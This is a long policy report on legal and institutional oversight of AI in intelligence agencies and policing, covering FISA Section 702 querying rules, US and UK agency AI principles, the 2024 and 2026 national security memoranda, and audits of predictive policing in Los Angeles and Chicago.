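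Errors make all of this more serious. An agency can test whether a model recognises a military base because somebody knows the right answer. But if the model predicts that a person will carry out an attack and none follows, the agency may not know whether the prediction was wrong or something prevented the attack. The same problem applies to a list of people who "may" be planning a protest.

The agencies' published explanation of the 2023 rules, *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, offers a partial answer. It describes processing as work done before an analyst runs a query, such as labelling or indexing, and says analysts often cannot search data without it. The minimization rules in NSA (2023) also do not permit anything the querying rules forbid. On this view, the rules cover whatever tool an analyst uses, because a person who wants to see the contents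 still has to make a proper query.

The Texas note goes further and argues that AI cannot run queries by itself under the present rules. Someone has to give factual reasons before looking at the data, and a model would probably have to look at the data to find those reasons. If the FISA court accepts this argument, an agency could not let a model search the database for suspects on its own.

But this argument does not answer Patel's example, in which a human analyst starts the search. With a person in charge, the search must still have a foreign intelligence purpose. However, a request about a type of behaviour is not a US-person query, so the strictest safeguards do not apply. Patel is therefore right that there is a gap, although some rules still apply.

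A much simpler FBI tool shows how long such a gap can last. Starting in 2014, agents could run a search and then pick a participant from a menu to see only that person's communications. The FBI treated this as sorting the results, so it did not record the selections or ask agents to justify them. The Justice Department raised the problem in a review in August 2024 and concluded the following February that each selection was a new query. The FBI switched the feature off and rebuilt it to record every use.

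The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the risk to privacy was probably small, since the filter almost always showed messages that the agent had already retrieved. The Brennan Center, where Patel works, has warned that abuses through FBI querying tools are probably going undetected. Both can be right, because nobody can reconstruct how often agents used the filter. The episode supports the agencies' claim that old rules can apply to new tools, but it also shows that officials may take years to notice that the rules apply, even to a tool as simple as a menu.

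### What the 2026 bills would change

The main reform proposal is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which has sponsors in both parties. According to ARI, the bill would let agencies check whether an American appears in the Section 702 database but would require a warrant to read the contents. If there were an imminent threat of death or serious injury, officials could read the contents without a warrant but would have to explain why to the FISA court and Congress within 14 days. The bill would also restrict purchases of personal data.

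Intelligence officials object that they often search early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. The bill partly addresses this objection by allowing the initial check. An earlier version of the warrant rule, which Laperruque supports, also made exceptions for searches for malicious software and for people who consent, such as the possible victims of a kidnapping plot. In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Critics in Just Security's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* collection say a rival 2026 proposal from House Speaker Mike Johnson would put no limits on searches for Americans.

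Supporters of the Government Surveillance Reform Act disagree about how far it would address AI. ARI presents the warrant requirement as a protection against AI analysis of Americans' messages. The requirement would help when an analyst asks a model about a named American. But the Texas note describes it as applying to searches for Americans' information, and points out that the concerns behind it are more than a decade old. Unless the final text also covers searches that identify Americans without naming them, the request about protesters could fall outside the warrant requirement as well.

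Patel supports the bill but wants Congress to add rules for language models. Agencies would have to disclose how they train the models, how well the models perform and how the models affect Americans. They would also have to show that the limits on searching, keeping and unmasking data still work when analysts use AI. These disclosures would give overseers evidence they now lack, but they would not require anyone to get permission for a search.

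Congress could close more of the gap by basing the warrant rule on what a search reveals. The agency would need a warrant before software showed an analyst the contents of an identifiable American's messages, whether or not the analyst had typed a name. It would also have to record what the model searched and returned, for auditors to check. But ordinary keyword searches also turn up Americans' messages, so analysts might need permission far more often than they do now. The agencies would also have to know which people in the database are American, yet they have never been able to say how many Americans' messages they hold.

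## The agencies' own AI rules, and the laws that exempt them

Agencies and presidents, rather than courts and legislatures, have written most of the rules specifically for AI in intelligence and defence. Between 2020 and 2024, American policy grew from short lists of principles into a detailed framework that banned some uses. President Trump revoked the framework in June 2026. Europe's general AI laws largely exclude national security.

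### Principles without an enforcer

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, for use both in and out of combat. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* sets them out:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
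- **Traceable:** staff understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses.
- **Governable:** the department can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

A reviewer could check whether a system has defined uses and an off switch. "Appropriate" judgment is harder to check, because the people using a system can largely decide what is appropriate. The principles also name no inspector and set no penalty for a breach.

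The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, drafted the Pentagon's AI principles, and the Pentagon changed some of the wording. The board's *AI Principles* says people should remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its development and use, but the final text omits outcomes. The Pentagon also promised to "minimize" unintended bias, where the board had written "avoid". But it strengthened the board's statement that people "should" exercise judgment by changing "should" to "will".

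In July 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued six AI principles for the American intelligence agencies. They commit the agencies to obey the law, be transparent and accountable, be objective, keep people at the centre, make systems secure, and draw on scientific advice. A longer framework adds questions for staff to consider when they buy, build or use a system, but it is a guide rather than a checklist, and each agency applies it to itself. *Comments of Patrick G. Eddington* (2024), a submission to the PCLOB, objected that the agencies' standards for deciding when a tool is ready for use were not public, so no independent expert could judge them.

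GCHQ published its own paper, *Pioneering a New National Security*, in February 2021. In it, the agency promised to use AI fairly and transparently and to produce an ethical code of practice. It also said its use of AI would have to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality that already governed its surveillance. Only those tests had legal force. A judicial commissioner can refuse a warrant that fails them, but nobody outside GCHQ has the job of enforcing the paper's other promises.

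### The 2024 framework

In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, in which the White House (2024) promoted the technology's use and called for the protection of civil liberties, privacy and safety. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Among other things, it barred agencies from using AI to:

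- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer a person's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- replace the human in steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

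Some of the bans added little to existing law. One prohibited agencies from using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal. The word "solely" also left agencies wide discretion, since an agency that wanted to watch a protest group could usually find a second reason, as the FBI did for COINTELPRO.

A larger category of "high-impact" uses was allowed with safeguards. It included using biometrics to track people in real time and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the benefits and risks in writing, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. A separate Pentagon directive covered autonomous weapons.

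An example from Eddington helps show how much protection this gave. An FBI agent gives an AI tool records of a person who has bought a rifle, 1,000 rounds of ammunition and two books associated with extremists. The person has also been in contact with someone convicted over the January 2021 Capitol riot and talked to a white supremacist leader at a gun show. The tool suggests that this person "may be on the path to radicalization". In fact, the person is a doctoral student who studies extremism and comes from a family of gun owners.

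If the FBI ran this tool on a national security system, it would probably have counted as high-impact under the framework. The Bureau would have had to test it and teach agents how it could fail, which might have prevented the mistake. But the Bureau would not have had to tell the student, because the framework provided for notice and appeals only when AI contributed to a decision against the government's own employees or recruits.

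Agencies mostly checked their own systems. A reviewer who had not helped to develop the system was supposed to evaluate it, "to the extent practicable". That reviewer could be the agency's chief AI officer, who was also responsible for promoting the use of AI and removing barriers to it. The officer normally chaired the agency's AI governance board as well, and could waive the safeguards for up to a year at a time.

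Waivers had some limits. The officer had to report each one to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies had to publish how many they had granted, and privacy officers had to include the details in reports that, under a 2007 law, also go to Congress and the PCLOB. Outsiders could therefore learn that an agency had waived a safeguard, though usually only afterward.

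If staff misused AI, privacy officers were to report it to the agency's leaders, who had to have a way to hold people accountable. The White House framework specified no penalties and gave nobody a right to sue. Apart from the reports to Congress and the PCLOB, the framework mostly provided internal control rather than oversight.

### Traces of the scandals

The evidence that past scandals shaped these rules is mostly circumstantial. The Defense Innovation Board gave four reasons why the Pentagon needed AI principles: the high stakes, competition with authoritarian states over norms, the need for trust inside and outside the department, and the chance to repair its ties with universities and industry. None of these refers to a scandal. The board thought relations with industry had been deteriorating for thirty years, since long before Google's staff objected to Project Maven.

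But the board was working on the principles in 2018, the year of that protest. Jack Shanahan, the general who helped present them to reporters in 2020, had previously run Project Maven. The dispute very likely influenced the principles, which were intended partly to win back technology companies.

The intelligence agencies' principles have a clearer link to Snowden. Their commitment to openness refers to transparency principles that the director of national intelligence adopted in 2015 in response to the leaks. GCHQ's paper relies on the Investigatory Powers Act, which also followed the leaks.

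The 2024 framework does not mention any past scandal, but parts of it use the language of earlier reforms. Its ban on tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights resembles a provision of the 1978 surveillance law that bars the FISA court from treating an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities protected by the First Amendment. Agencies also had to decide what to do with AI models trained on information they later found they had obtained improperly. The NSA faced a simpler version of this problem after the court's 2011 ruling on upstream collection because it could delete the messages, but deleting messages does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

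The scandals therefore seem to have influenced AI policy mainly through surveillance law. Officials who wrote rules for AI inherited concepts and safeguards from earlier reforms, whether or not they were thinking about the Church Committee or Snowden.

### What remained in late 2026

The Pentagon changed its approach first. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, now called the Department of War (2026). In it, he told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, including its provision that contracts must permit any lawful use.

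The strategy neither mentions nor revokes the 2020 principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy also left the department's long-standing preference for human control formally in place, but warned that commanders might interpret that preference differently or ignore it. The principles may still be official policy, but no statute imposes them, so the new board could presumably waive requirements based on them.

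The 2024 framework lasted until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which revoked Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Its only specific sanction is that companies can lose their contracts for repeatedly acting against the policy, and it sets out no penalty for officials who misuse AI.

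The ban on unlawful surveillance does not help where the law is unclear, such as when an analyst asks a language model to find people planning a protest. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complains more broadly that the administration did not replace the old lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. It also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have rights too.

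Two former officials were more favourable. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Michael Horowitz, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, since both administrations wanted people in the chain of command to answer for AI. His main doubt is whether this White House will respect the institutions meant to restrain it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, even describes the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn toward caution. That reading fits the administration's treatment of AI companies better than its treatment of its own agencies.

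Horowitz is right about the shared aim, but the 2024 framework was much easier to audit than a general duty to be accountable. It gave overseers specific things to look for, such as a missing risk assessment or a rise in the number of waivers.

Some of that detail could return. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and add a classified annex. Where appropriate, the new policy was supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies, which include safeguards for high-impact AI. The weapons update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The intelligence agencies' 2020 principles predate Biden's memorandum, so its revocation does not clearly affect them, but agencies have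 to revise all their AI policies to match the new memorandum.

In June 2024, before the framework existed, Eddington warned that such guidance can change with each administration and urged Congress to legislate. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, also wants Congress to set the limits. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a bill with requirements for high-impact AI, modelled partly on Biden's memorandum. To last, such a law would have to spell out the requirements itself, because one that only referred agencies to the memorandum would have lost much of its content when Trump revoked the memorandum.

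### Laws that stop at national security

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places strict duties on others. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. For example, the Act bans certain kinds of crime prediction, but an intelligence agency could use the same software for national security. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, a tool built for an intelligence agency has to comply with the Act if an ordinary police force starts using it for law enforcement.

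The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

Britain has no general AI law, but it exempts the intelligence agencies from parts of other laws that would affect their use of AI. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to them. The Data Protection Act 2018 gives them a separate set of rules, many of which they can set aside when national security requires it. A minister can sign a certificate confirming the need, and the certificate is conclusive unless someone successfully challenges it before a tribunal.

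Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that British agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". Privacy International, a campaign group that has often taken the agencies to court, had to piece together its account from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. "Few guardrails" is too strong for the collection of messages, which requires warrants that judges review. It is fairer for the AI models, because a warrant to intercept messages does not establish whether the software used to analyse them is accurate.

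### Whether the exemptions are justified

The best argument for exemption is the need for secrecy. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document how they work and, in many cases, to register them. A public entry describing a tool that detects foreign agents could help those agents avoid it. The EU also has limited authority over national security, which its treaties leave to each member state. The agencies already answer to surveillance laws, special courts and parliamentary committees, and new rules could conflict with the existing ones.

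A 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakens the argument about national authority. Privacy International had challenged the bulk collection of communications records under Britain's 1984 telecommunications law. Britain argued that this was a matter of national security and so outside EU law, but the court ruled that EU law applied because the scheme imposed duties on phone and internet companies. An EU law could therefore place some duties on companies that sell AI to intelligence agencies, but the AI Act's legislators chose not to do so.

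Existing surveillance laws mainly control how agencies collect and search data. They were not designed to measure how often a model wrongly labels someone a threat. If AI law exempts the agencies and surveillance law does not cover these errors, the agencies have to check their own models.

Intelligence agencies have a poor record of reviewing themselves. The NSA broke the rules with its alert list for more than two years before the FISA court found out, and the FBI used its unrecorded filter for about a decade. Internal checks can still work, and the FBI's compliance improved after 2023, but by then Congress, the court and the PCLOB were all monitoring its compliance figures.

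The need for secrecy justifies withholding details of a system from the public, but it is a weak reason to exempt the system from independent testing. The AI Act offers a compromise for police and border agencies, which register many of their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that regulators can see but the public cannot. Governments could do something similar for intelligence agencies, with a national body whose inspectors have security clearances.

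## Predictive policing and the audits that ended it

Outsiders rarely get to test an intelligence agency's software, but city police departments find it harder to keep inspectors out. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago published reviews of systems that police had used for years to forecast crime. Both found poor data and loose rules. By April 2020 both cities had abandoned the programs, though the reviews may not have been the reason.

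Predictive policing comes in two kinds. Place-based systems forecast where crime will occur, and person-based systems estimate who is likely to commit or suffer it.

### Forecasting places

PredPol was a commercial place-based program that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) first used in 2011. By 2019 the department used it to predict car theft and to predict burglary and theft from cars. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the software used ten years of records of each crime's type, place, date and time, with no information about individuals. It marked 500-by-500-foot squares on a map where crime was most likely in the next 12 hours. Officers who were not answering calls drove to the squares to be seen there.

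The method treats crimes like earthquakes, which tend to have aftershocks nearby. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected crime rate in one area:

rate = μ + the sum, over all past crimes there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the area's background rate, θ is how strongly one crime tends to set off others, and ω is how fast that effect fades. If ω were 0.1 per day, a week-old burglary would add about half as much to today's forecast as one that had just happened. The formula counts only incidents in police records, so it predicts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

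### Scoring people

Operation LASER, which the LAPD started in its Newton area in 2011 and had extended to 16 of its 21 areas by 2018, included a person-based system. Its designers compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours. Analysts read arrest reports and officers' notes of street interviews, picked out people linked to violence or guns, and gave them points. From 2017 the formula was:

- 5 points for being a gang member
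- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years
- 5 points for each incident involving a gun in the past two years
- 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years

A gang member on parole with two violent-crime arrests, one gun incident and three contacts would score 28. Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points as "chronic offenders" and give officers a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and vehicles. The approved bulletin carried a warning that being on the list was not a legal reason to stop anyone. Officers could send the person a letter, knock on the door, or check for warrants and parole violations. In the place-based part of LASER, analysts mapped zones around clusters of gun crime.

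A person could have worked out a LASER score by hand. Software from the data company Palantir combined the records, but analysts chose whom to score.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List relied more on statistics. The first version, in 2013, estimated a person's risk of being murdered from two numbers: how many murder victims had been arrested with that person, and how many had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. Later versions used other information, including age, past shootings and assaults against the person, and arrests for violence or weapons. They predicted whether someone would be involved in a shooting within 18 months, as either attacker or victim.

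The first version of the list named 426 people, but by July 2018, 399,412 people had scores, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score, but people who had been shot and never arrested did not.

Police used the scores to help decide whom to visit with offers of social services, and may also have used them to choose people for tougher prosecution. The scores were of little help in choosing between these responses because they did not separate likely killers from likely victims.

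### The feedback problem

Police records depend partly on where police go, which can mislead a place-based system even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose districts A and B have exactly the same amount of crime, but the police start with 55 recorded crimes in A and 45 in B. They have one patrol, which records ten crimes a week wherever it works, and nobody records crime in the other district. If the patrol always goes where the records are higher, it goes to A every week:

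| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| After 1 week | 65 | 45 | 59% |
| After 10 weeks | 155 | 45 | 78% |
| After 52 weeks | 575 | 45 | 93% |

After a year, A appears to have almost 13 times as much crime as B. The patrol has never visited B, so the police have no data that could correct the mistake.

A milder rule would divide the patrol's time in proportion to the records. In the first week A would get 55 percent of the time and 5.5 of the ten new records, and B would get the other 4.5. The totals would be 60.5 and 49.5, so A's share would still be 55 percent. On average, more data would neither widen nor close the gap between the two shares.

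Ensign and colleagues proved this using an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black one for each in district B. Every day the police draw a ball to decide which district to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting numbers. Starting with 55 red and 45 black balls, it would usually settle between about 50 and 60 percent. Starting with 11 and 9, the range would be wider, roughly 44 to 66 percent, because each new ball shifts the share more when there are few records.

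The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, a fair split would send about 52 percent of patrols to B. In the model, B eventually gets all of them, because police respond to its extra records by sending more patrols, which produce more records. This could take a very long time. From an even start, B's records would have to grow more than 80-fold before B received even 60 percent of patrols.

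The drift is faster when the gap in crime is larger and the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the drift using estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods, where a fair split would have sent 56.7 percent of patrols to the first. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending all patrols to that neighbourhood.

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose paper *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) tested PredPol's method on drug crime. They compared police records with public health data on drug use and found that the software would keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods while its forecasts moved further from the true pattern.

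Drug crime is close to the worst case for feedback, because police find much of it themselves. Los Angeles used PredPol for car crime, which owners often report whether or not an officer is nearby, so the feedback there was probably weaker. In the simulations, adding residents' reports reduced the error but did not remove it.

A fairly simple repair is to count discovered crimes less where police patrol more. Suppose neighbourhoods A and B get 90 and 10 patrols, and each patrol finds one crime. If the system keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine-tenths of those from B, it has nine from each, correctly showing equal crime. This works only if officers are equally good at finding crime in both places and equally likely to record it. If they treat one neighbourhood more harshly, that bias stays in the data.

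LASER had its own feedback loop. The bulletins encouraged officers to look for people on the list, and a "quality" contact could add a point to a person's score. Officials told the auditors that only contacts involving a gun counted, but none of the program documents the auditors received defined the term.

### Evidence that the forecasts worked

The best evidence for PredPol comes from a randomised trial in three LAPD areas and a test of its forecasts in Kent, England. According to the LAPD audit, crime was almost twice as likely to occur in places the software chose as in places human analysts chose, and patrols in the software's locations reduced expected crime by 7.4 percent, about twice the reduction from patrols based on the analysts' maps.

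This result is meaningful because the trial compared the software with what police would otherwise have done. But the fall under the analysts' maps was not statistically significant, and a significant result for only one method does not prove that the two differ. PredPol's developers also helped write the study. Graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised that conflict of interest with the Police Commission in April 2019, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*.

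A second study of the same trial found no significant difference in the proportion of minority people among those arrested, whether police used PredPol or the analysts' maps. That is good evidence that PredPol did not skew arrests much more than the maps did. But both methods relied on police records, so they could have shared a bias.

Trials elsewhere were less encouraging. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* found that another forecasting system, tested in Louisiana, did not reduce property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing. It could not determine whether the idea was wrong, the police had not carried it out properly, or the experiment was too small. In Philadelphia, police randomly assigned districts to different responses to the forecasts. Property crime was 31 percent lower than expected where a marked car patrolled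 the predicted squares, but the result was not statistically significant because so few crimes occurred in such small areas.

In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol's maker had produced for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, less than half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. For burglary the success rate was 0.1 percent.

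The Plainfield count and the Los Angeles trial are consistent. Crime in any one small square during a single shift is rare, so software can do twice as well as an analyst and still be wrong nearly every time. The Markup's count shows that officers could learn little from a forecast about what would happen in a particular place, but it doesn't show whether the software was better than an analyst, because The Markup did not compare the two.

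Person-based forecasts have the same difficulty with rare events. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of Chicago's list for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In the following year, 3 of the 426 people on the list became murder victims. This rate of 0.7 percent was more than 200 times the rate for residents without a criminal record, so the list identified people in danger. But it missed 402 of the city's 405 murder victims, and 423 of the people on it were not killed.

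Saunders and colleagues found that people on the list were no less likely to be killed or shot than similar people who were not on it, but were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The most likely explanation, which the police offered, is that detectives looked through the list for suspects. The arrest finding rests on only nine arrests, but it is troubling because the model was built to find likely victims. Police commanders had received almost no guidance on how to help the people on the list, and most simply told officers to make contact with them.

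The model's developers later reported that 29 percent of the 400 people with the highest scores in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This is far better than the first version's result, although the improved version predicted a broader and more common outcome. There was no independent evaluation of versions 2 to 5, even though police were using them.

### What the inspectors found

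The Los Angeles audit followed years of protest. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, writes in *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities* that it formed in 2011 to oppose a national security program that let police keep secret files on people for harmless acts such as taking photographs. It later campaigned against LASER and PredPol. In August 2018 the Police Commission, the department's civilian oversight body, ordered its inspector general to review both programs. CNN Business (2019) attributed the audit to a "community backlash".

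The audit, published in March 2019, found 637 people in the chronic offender database. Only 255 of them had detailed scores, and of those, 44 percent had no more than one arrest for a violent crime and about half had no gun-related arrests. Some police areas ignored the scores and chose people on officers' recommendations, and three included people with records only of property crime. Another 112 people had zero points, apparently because nobody had scored them.

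The auditors also looked up the race of the 233 people still active on the list. The comparison is with everyone the LAPD arrested for serious violent crimes from 2012 to 2018:

| | Active chronic offenders | Violent-crime arrests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |

On these figures, the list was no more skewed by race than arrests for violence. It could still have been unfair, because arrests can reflect biased policing as well as crime. Black people were heavily overrepresented on the list, since they make up less than a tenth of the city's population. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, puts the Black share of people targeted at nearly half. The audit's lower figure is probably more reliable for August 2018, when the department suspended the database, but it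 excludes people police had already marked inactive.

LASER seems to have had a limited effect on most of the people on its list. Officers who went looking for them usually failed to find them, and the auditors could clearly link only one complaint and one minor use of force to the program. However, the auditors could not tell from the records whether LASER had prompted about half of the entries, including most arrests and stops, so its effect could have been larger.

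The audit could not determine whether either program reduced crime. Violent crime in LASER zones fell by 5 percent from 2017 to 2018, compared with 4 percent outside them. Zones did better than their surroundings in seven police areas, and the same or worse in six. The measure of police presence was also unreliable. About half the recorded hours came from empty parked cars, partly because three zones contained police buildings.

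PredPol's data had similar faults. Two systems tracked patrols in its squares, and for one year in the Devonshire area, one recorded 3,877 hours and the other 901. Three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, so many were probably officers driving past.

In an earlier evaluation of LASER, Uchida and Swatt (2013) found that gun crime had fallen significantly in Newton compared with other areas. Murders there dropped from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but murders in a single area can vary a great deal from year to year. Uchida and Swatt also worked for the company that had helped design the program. The auditors knew of no later study of LASER in Newton or any of the other areas that adopted it.

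Chicago's inspector general found that the police had not updated scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The scores also counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. One district commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16 percent as members. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff's office had access to them and prosecutors sometimes received them.

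Auditors could find most of these faults without understanding the software. They asked for the rules, compared them with what officers did, and checked the records. Inspectors could examine a more advanced AI system in much the same way, although they would need further tests to find out why it made a particular mistake.

### How the programs ended

The LAPD had begun to scale back predictive policing before the audit appeared. It stopped issuing its lists of chronic offenders in August 2018, but the public did not find out until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). At a Police Commission meeting on 9 April, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department could not also suspend its place-based tools until someone had evaluated them. Police chief Michel Moore replied that losing PredPol would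 put officers at a disadvantage.

The department ended LASER the next day. Its spokesman said the data were "inconsistent" and that the police wanted to reassess them. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith saw the decision as a recognition that the programs had "eroded public trust". The audit clearly mattered, since the police repeated one of its main findings when they explained the decision. But the commission might never have ordered the audit without the campaign.

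It is less clear why the department dropped PredPol. In a memo of 15 April 2020, Moore announced that it would stop using the program immediately, citing the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, BuzzFeed News reported. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejected this explanation and credited "the community rising up". The coalition had organised a letter from 450 academics the previous October and had written to the commission again five weeks before the decision (Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, 2020).

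The city had frozen new contracts, and Moore said that keeping PredPol would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The audit had found that the LAPD was getting the software free, but that arrangement may have been about to end. Moore's explanation is also compatible with the view that the campaign and the audit ended the program. They had made PredPol unpopular and left its benefit unproven, and a department that has to save money will more readily drop such a program.

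Chicago's program probably ended mainly because its funding ran out. The police had received $3.8 million in federal grants for the models, and the last grant ended in September 2019. They had no plan to pay for the work afterwards and had not obtained a copy of the model from the university that built it. They shut the program down on 1 November. The inspector general was already reviewing it but did not publish the findings until almost three months later.

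### What police use now

Los Angeles replaced the programs with a broader strategy, which LAPD officers described in *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021). The coalition saw this as the same surveillance under a friendlier name, and compared the police's cooperation with reform groups to the FBI's COINTELPRO. The comparison is strained, because the FBI secretly sabotaged lawful groups, while the police mostly worked with consultants and advisory boards that the public could identify. But the coalition was right that interest in forecasting had survived. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and marketed itself as a tool for police accountability before it closed at the end of 2023.

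These results concern fairly simple models from the 2010s, and newer ones could be more accurate. Better accuracy alone would not solve the feedback problem or determine how officers should respond to a prediction.

Some police forces still forecast crime. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British forces had used predictive tools, most of them place-based. That August, the British government announced funding for a crime map, planned for 2030, that would use AI to predict where knife crime will happen.

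In Los Angeles, attention has moved to tools that track and identify. Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and record where and when each one appeared. In July 2026 a Los Angeles Police Commission document noted that the LAPD had expanded its use of these readers and added cameras, and that this had raised questions about privacy, how long police keep the data, and whether the readers reduce crime. Residents are buying some of the equipment. Knock LA reported that a homeowners' group in the wealthy Cheviot Hills neighbourhood raised $200,000 in 2024 for cameras that it would donate to the police for five years. Donations like this could repeat the feedback problem of predictive policing, even though plate readers do not forecast anything, because police will collect more evidence in the places that can afford cameras.

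## City approval laws and bans

The audits in Los Angeles and Chicago came after police had used their software for years. To have tools reviewed earlier, many American cities have passed surveillance ordinances, which require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before police buy or use it. These laws have forced police to disclose a great deal, but councils have seldom used them to refuse a tool. A few places have banned crime prediction outright.

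### How Oakland's law works

Oakland, California, adopted its ordinance in 2018. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the steps in their revised form. Suppose the police want a new kind of camera:

1. Before anyone applies for a grant or invites bids, city staff notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, a body of nine volunteers.
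2. Staff write an impact report and a use policy. The report covers how the camera works, where it might go, its cost, its likely effect on civil liberties, the alternatives and its record elsewhere. The use policy sets binding rules on who can see the data, how long the police keep it and who else may receive it.
3. The commission advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it takes longer than 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice.
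4. The council votes at a public meeting. To approve the camera, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal safeguards civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
5. Each year the police report on how they used the camera, whom they shared data with, what complaints they received and whether it worked. The council then weighs costs and benefits again, and can end its use.
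6. Anyone can sue to enforce the law. People whom the city has surveilled in violation of it can recover at least $1,000, or $100 a day if that comes to more, plus legal fees.

The rules cover gifts as well as purchases, so Oakland police cannot accept a new type of camera from a homeowners' group without approval. They can skip the approval steps in a life-threatening emergency or at an event of 10,000 people or more, but must report the use afterwards. They could also keep using tools they already had until the council voted on them.

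The yearly review can be fairly routine. In April 2026 a sergeant presented a report to Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission on pen registers, which show whom a suspect communicates with but not what they say. The police agreed to add a statement that they had found no violations of the city's policy, and the vice-chair proposed a favourable recommendation (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, draft minutes, 2026).

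### Snowden and the local scandals

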